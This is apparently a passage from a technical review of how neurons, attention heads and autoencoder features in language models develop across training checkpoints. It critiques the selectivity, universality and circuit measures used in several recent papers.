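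The category estimate needs more caution than the others. If the 1,500 photographs cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, each class has only 1.5 on average. With exactly one photograph per class, the label would determine the activation, and uncorrected mutual information would reach its maximum for every unit, including random ones. This bias is unlikely to explain the jump in the late layers, because Muratore and colleagues correct for limited sampling and the random network shows no rise with depth on the same kind of sample.

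## Single neurons across the checkpoints of language models

A language model reads tokens (words or word fragments) and predicts the next one. It has no short list of classes like ImageNet's, so researchers tracking a unit's selectivity must first decide what the unit might be selective for. The simplest choice is the token the model is reading, because every token is its own label. A concept such as "work" covers many tokens, and someone has to decide which ones. For a grammatical property such as plural number, researchers often use pairs of sentences that differ only in that property.

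The noise problem is worse with tokens because some appear millions of times in a text collection and others only once. If a unit carries no information about tokens, its mean activation for a token that appears 10,000 times will typically be within a hundredth of a standard deviation of its overall mean. For a token that appears once, the difference is typically one standard deviation. The unit's "preferred token" will therefore usually be a rare one whose mean is high by chance. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences per token reduces the problem, and shuffling the labels shows how much of it remains.

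### Polysemantic units

Many units in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*). *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) attributes this to superposition, in which several features share one neuron. A high activation may therefore reflect the concept a researcher is studying or interference from something else.

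Suppose a unit outputs 2 for plural nouns, which make up 1% of the tokens, and 0 for everything else. Later in training it also outputs 2 for semicolons, another 1%. A researcher who recorded only its response to plural nouns would see no change. Its selectivity index (SI) for them falls only from 1 to 0.98, but its precision falls from 1 to 0.5, because half of the tokens that activate it are now semicolons. Whether the unit has become less selective therefore depends on the measure.

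### A neuron for "work"

*TopK Language Models* changes the model to try to reduce this mixing. For every token, each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers called the hidden state. In all but the last two layers, a TopK model keeps the 64 largest of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each position in the list, or dimension, counts as a unit.

The paper measures a unit's selectivity by its token entropy:

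H = −Σ p_d log p_d, where p_d = μ_d / Σ μ_d′

Here μ_d is the unit's response to token d, and the sums run over all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if the unit responds to only one token. It reaches its maximum, 10.4 in natural logarithms, if all the μ_d are equal.

As printed, the formula for μ_d adds up the unit's activations on token d and divides by the number of tokens in the whole text, instead of the number of times d appears. Common tokens therefore count for more. Two invented units with a vocabulary of four tokens show the effect:

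| Token | Share of the text | Unit A's mean activation | Unit B's mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| work | 10% | 1 | 7 |
| red | 10% | 1 | 7 |
| seven | 10% | 1 | 7 |
| Entropy as printed | | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| Entropy from mean activations | | 1.39 | 1.23 |

Unit A responds equally to everything, but the printed formula rates it as the more selective of the two. This makes it hard to compare the values of two units. A fall in a unit's entropy between checkpoints can still be informative if the text stays the same, because the token frequencies don't change.

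The paper also computes a semantic entropy. It takes the tokens that activate a unit strongly, measures how similar each pair is in meaning, and calculates how widely those similarities are spread. A low value is supposed to mean that the tokens are related in meaning, but a unit whose tokens were all about equally unrelated could also score low, because the measure doesn't depend on how high the similarities are.

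In 24-layer TopK models, average token entropy is between 6 and 7 in the layers with the TopK limit, compared with 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of an ordinary model. The lowest values in the TopK layers also fall during training, which the paper interprets as units becoming specialised.

The limit itself could cause some of that fall, because it takes effect gradually. The model multiplies every activation outside the top 64 by a factor that shrinks from 1 to 0 over the first 4,000 of the 20,000 training steps. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for "work" and 1 for each of 999 other equally common tokens, and only the 4 is in the top 64. Even if no weight changes, the unit's token entropy falls from 6.9 at the start to 6.8 at step 3,600, then to 0 by step 4,000, as if the unit had suddenly specialised. Computing the entropy from the activations before the model applies the limit would avoid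 this.

The paper's main example is dimension 894, which responds to "work" in layer 22 of the trained model. Up to about step 1,000, it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. The top-64 limit can't explain all of the early response, because at step 1,000 the model still passed on activations outside the top 64 at three-quarters of their size.

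The researchers found this dimension by searching the trained model for units with low semantic entropy, so it had to be highly selective at the end of training. Its history doesn't show how a typical unit develops, and other dimensions may have responded to "work" early in training and then stopped.

They also added a constant to dimension 894 at every token while the model wrote a story. The story turned to a power plant and an engine. This is some evidence that the dimension influences what the model writes, though the printed sample is more about machinery than work. Adding the same constant to an arbitrary dimension would be a useful comparison.

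Units in ordinary models may develop differently, because the TopK limit makes a model worse. The largest TopK model correctly answered 32.6% of a set of easy science questions, while an ordinary model of the same width and depth answered 64.1%.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Nandan and colleagues avoid choosing a token or concept. They look for "universal" neurons, meaning those with a close match in GPT-2 models trained from other seeds. The excess correlation of neuron k is its best correlation in another model minus the rotated baseline mentioned earlier:

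excess = max_j corr(k, j) − max_j corr(k, j′)

where j runs over the neurons of the other model and j′ over random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. The best of thousands of correlations will be fairly high even if no single neuron is a real counterpart, and the mixtures show how high. If a neuron's best match correlates at 0.80 and its best mixture at 0.25, the excess is 0.55.

The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the cutoff, but it rises slightly with training at all three that Nandan and colleagues tried:

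| Step | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. If the universal neurons were chosen at random at each checkpoint, only about 6% would remain universal. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-to-middle ones.

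Many universal neurons can be new even when persistence is high. If 80% of the neurons that were universal at step 100,000 (4.74% of all neurons) remained universal, they would make up 3.8% of all neurons at step 200,000. About a third of the universal neurons at that step, or 1.8% of all neurons, would be new.

These checkpoints are too late to show how universal neurons form, because step 100,000 is a quarter of the way through training. The Pythia models had gone through both main learning phases by that step, although step counts aren't strictly comparable between model families. Most of the neurons could have become universal at step 1,000 or at step 90,000. Xu and colleagues list 609 public checkpoints for the same family of GPT-2 models, so researchers could examine earlier steps without training new models.

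The rise from 4.74% to 5.71% also doesn't show that neurons became more selective, because universality and selectivity are different properties. A neuron that becomes steadily more active towards the end of a text could be universal without preferring any token. There could also be a neuron that responds only to "work" but isn't universal, because no other model has one like it.

Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially. According to the paper, removing all the non-universal neurons had very little effect. Taken literally, this means the models hardly need about 95% of the neurons in their feedforward layers, which is difficult to believe. The result would be much less surprising if the comparison group was a smaller sample.

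### Attention heads that change roles

Attention heads are larger components than neurons, but their selectivity is easier to define because some of them follow a known pattern. For each token, a head draws information from earlier tokens, and the share it takes from each is called its attention. An induction head helps the model continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, the head attends to that B when A appears again, which helps the model predict B.

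*When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a preprint by Yongzhong Xu (2026), tracks such heads across the checkpoints of three language models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The test texts were random tokens with one repeated pair. A head's induction selectivity is its attention to the correct position divided by its average attention to other positions.

To find the noise floor, Xu replaced the correct position with a random one and recomputed the selectivity, with 500 random draws at each of five Pythia checkpoints:

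| Step | 99th percentile, random position | Maximum, random position | Maximum, correct position | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7 | 125 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

The 99th percentile stays between 1.45 and 2.08, so a cutoff based on it works at every checkpoint. The maximum varies a hundredfold because some heads put nearly all their attention on one position, and the ratio is very large if a random draw picks that position. At three of the five checkpoints, a cutoff at the maximum would have rejected even the best induction head.

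Pythia 1B has 128 heads, so only about one should exceed the 99th percentile by chance, far fewer than the 20 to 43 that did. But that percentile is a single noise floor for the whole model, so it wouldn't show whether a particular head or neuron had become noisier.

The models learned induction early, but the heads responsible for it changed. Xu compared the heads that passed a much stricter cutoff of 50 when induction first appeared with those that passed it at the end of training. The Jaccard index (intersection over union) of the two sets was 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

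Different histories can produce the same index. In OLMo, no early head dropped out and the final set has three heads, so an index of 0.33 is consistent with one early head joined by two later ones. In OLMoE, the values of the two most selective early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. These sets are so small that one or two heads can change the index a lot, and each model has only one training run.

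Some heads still contributed to accuracy after losing their selectivity. In Pythia, removing the early heads that later lost their selectivity lowered accuracy on the repeated pairs by 10.2 percentage points when induction first appeared, but had no harmful effect at the end of training. By then, these heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text. In OLMoE, removing the heads that had lost their selectivity still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end. The induction selectivity of one of these heads had fallen from 156 to 1, yet removing it alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than removing random heads from the same layer.

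That head had changed roles. It now attended from a token to the token's previous appearance, which Xu describes as an earlier step in the same computation. Accuracy on the test was only about 4% to 5% by then, so a loss of 3.1 points is a large share of it, but it is also a small absolute change based on few correct answers. A neuron could change roles in the same way. If researchers measure its selectivity for only one pattern, they can see that it has lost that selectivity, but not whether it has become useless or taken on a related role.

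### Ranking neurons by their effect

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) starts from a neuron's effect instead of its selectivity. It studies how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". The models could hardly do this at step 512. Pythia-1b got both sentences of a pair right 99.0% of the time by step 2,000, and 94.8% of the time at the end of training.

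The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred the correct verb by the agreement gap:

m = log p(correct verb) − log p(wrong verb)

They then gave each neuron a score, averaged over 400 pairs:

score = v · ∂m/∂v

where v is the neuron's activation at the subject ("key" or "keys") and ∂m/∂v is how much the gap would change per unit of activation. They computed this slope on a simplified, locally linear copy of the model. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.1 scores 0.2, an estimate of how much it adds to the gap.

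This is only an estimate, so Yao and colleagues tested the top-ranked neurons together by changing their activations:

- Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when each neuron outputs its average value.
- Sufficiency is how far the model moves towards the opposite verb when the neurons take their activations from the other sentence of the pair, as a share of the full difference between the sentences.

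Suppose the gap is 3.48 for "key" and −3.48 when the subject changes to "keys". If averaging the neurons lowers the gap to 1.74, their necessity is 50%. If swapping their activations lowers it to 0, their sufficiency is also 50%, because 0 is halfway between 3.48 and −3.48.

The researchers then estimated the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that reached 50% on both tests. In Pythia-1b it fell from 555 to a few dozen:

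| Step | Neurons needed | Also in the previous set | Jaccard index with the previous set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 0.47 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 0.67 |

Yao and colleagues report overlap as a share of the smaller set. At step 18,000 this overlap is 100%, but the Jaccard index, calculated here from their counts, is only 0.50. Most of the neurons needed earlier became unnecessary, and those needed later came mostly from the earlier set.

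The small rise at step 50,000 may not be real, because the researchers tested only sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 neurons and so on, and interpolated between them. The early fall is much larger than that uncertainty, and they found it in other training runs too. In the eight Pythia-410m runs that trained normally, the number fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end.

Two other runs had sudden jumps in training loss, and their sets of neurons changed almost completely. In one, none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end. In the other, the set grew from 35 neurons to 255, and only one neuron was in both sets. These runs show that the method can detect a replacement when one happens, which makes the overlap in the normal runs more convincing.

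Fewer neurons could also be needed because the ranking improved. If the scores are less accurate at step 2,000, useful neurons will be ranked lower, and it will take more neurons to reach 50%. Yao and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a different way of computing the slope. The top 16 neurons again achieved little at step 2,000 and much more at the end. But both rankings depend on slopes, so they could share the same weakness.

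For the final checkpoint, the researchers built a smaller circuit by hand, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, and all ten are selective for plurals. One in layer 5 has a mean activation of 3.31 for plural nouns and −0.10 for singular ones. The negative value gives it an SI of 1.06, above the nominal maximum of 1. The published activations come only from the final checkpoint, so they don't show when these neurons became selective. Repeating the measurement at every checkpoint would show whether their selectivity appeared before, after or together with their effect on the verb.

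A neuron's selectivity also doesn't show where its output goes. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information from the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 was the most important, and many of the neurons worked through it instead. Selectivity doesn't show whether a neuron helps, either. Five of the 18 neurons in the circuit respond to the subject's number but push towards the wrong verb, and averaging out all five increased the agreement gap by about 25%.

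### Features instead of neurons

A plural detector may still be polysemantic, because tests with nouns and a few other words can't show everything that activates it in ordinary text. Sparse autoencoders try to separate such meanings by rewriting a layer's activations x as a combination of a few active features:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant list of numbers, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is the feature's direction, a pattern across all the units in the layer. The invented unit that responds to both plural nouns and semicolons could then contribute to two features with one meaning each.

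Researchers can't follow autoencoder features by index number, as they can neurons, because autoencoders trained separately at two checkpoints number their features independently. The two autoencoders may also learn different features. *TopK Language Models* cites evidence that this happens even when autoencoders are trained on the same activations with different random seeds. If a feature is missing at one checkpoint, either the language model hasn't learned it or the autoencoder has failed to find it.

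According to *TopK Language Models*, Inaba and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints using only summary statistics. This avoids matching features one by one, but it can't show how any single feature changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which applies a fixed autoencoder to a model's later training, notes that researchers have made only limited use of autoencoders to study how models change. A fixed autoencoder has the same features at every checkpoint, so they don't need to be matched, but it can't include a feature that appears only at checkpoints it never trained on.

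Xu and colleagues instead train a chain of autoencoders, each starting from the weights of the one before. The language model changes little between neighbouring checkpoints, so feature 17 in one autoencoder usually develops from feature 17 in the previous one. In Pythia-410m, features for single tokens, such as "century", were present from the beginning, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication in code, formed gradually.

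The token features at step 0 aren't evidence of learning, because every occurrence of "century" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and even random weights will give those occurrences similar activations. These features are the language-model equivalent of face units in an untrained image classifier.

To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues take the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they compute how similar the model's activations are for those inputs, and subtract the similarity between random inputs. For concept features, the result starts low, rises and levels off. But choosing inputs at the final checkpoint favours a rise, as choosing units there does. Repeating the measurement with inputs chosen at an early checkpoint would show how many groups of inputs with similar activations early in training later became less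 similar.

The features' directions also kept changing after their meanings had settled. With a fixed autoencoder, this drift could look like a feature weakening. However, each of the chained autoencoders is trained further, so changes in the language model can't be fully separated from changes in the autoencoder. Xu and colleagues report a check that they say shows the way features settle isn't merely a product of their method.

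Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoid matching by training one network on several checkpoints at once. This network, called a crosscoder, computes a single set of feature activations from all the checkpoints together:

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_c x_c + b)

where x_c is the layer's activations at checkpoint c and W_c is a separate set of weights for that checkpoint. Each checkpoint also has its own direction for every feature. Feature 17 is therefore the same feature throughout by construction, even if its direction changes.

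Because all the checkpoints share one activation, that activation can't show when a feature appeared. Bayazit and colleagues instead estimate how much removing the feature would affect the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint, and divide each effect by the total. They call the result RelIE, short for relative indirect effect. Here are four features from Pythia-1B:

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
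|---|---|---|---|
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The row for plural nouns fits the timing that Yao and colleagues found with single neurons. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so 1 billion tokens is roughly step 500 and 4 billion is roughly step 1,900. Between those steps, the feature went from almost no effect to its largest share, and Pythia-1b learned to choose the right verb.

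The values are shares, so they don't show how large the effects are. A feature with effects of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 gets the same values as one with effects of 1, 1 and 2. The formula also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so a feature that hurt the model's choice at one checkpoint and helped it equally at another gets the same value at both.

With only three checkpoints, the crosscoder also can't show whether the plural feature became important suddenly or gradually between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Adding checkpoints in between would help, but each one needs its own weights and directions for all 16,384 features.
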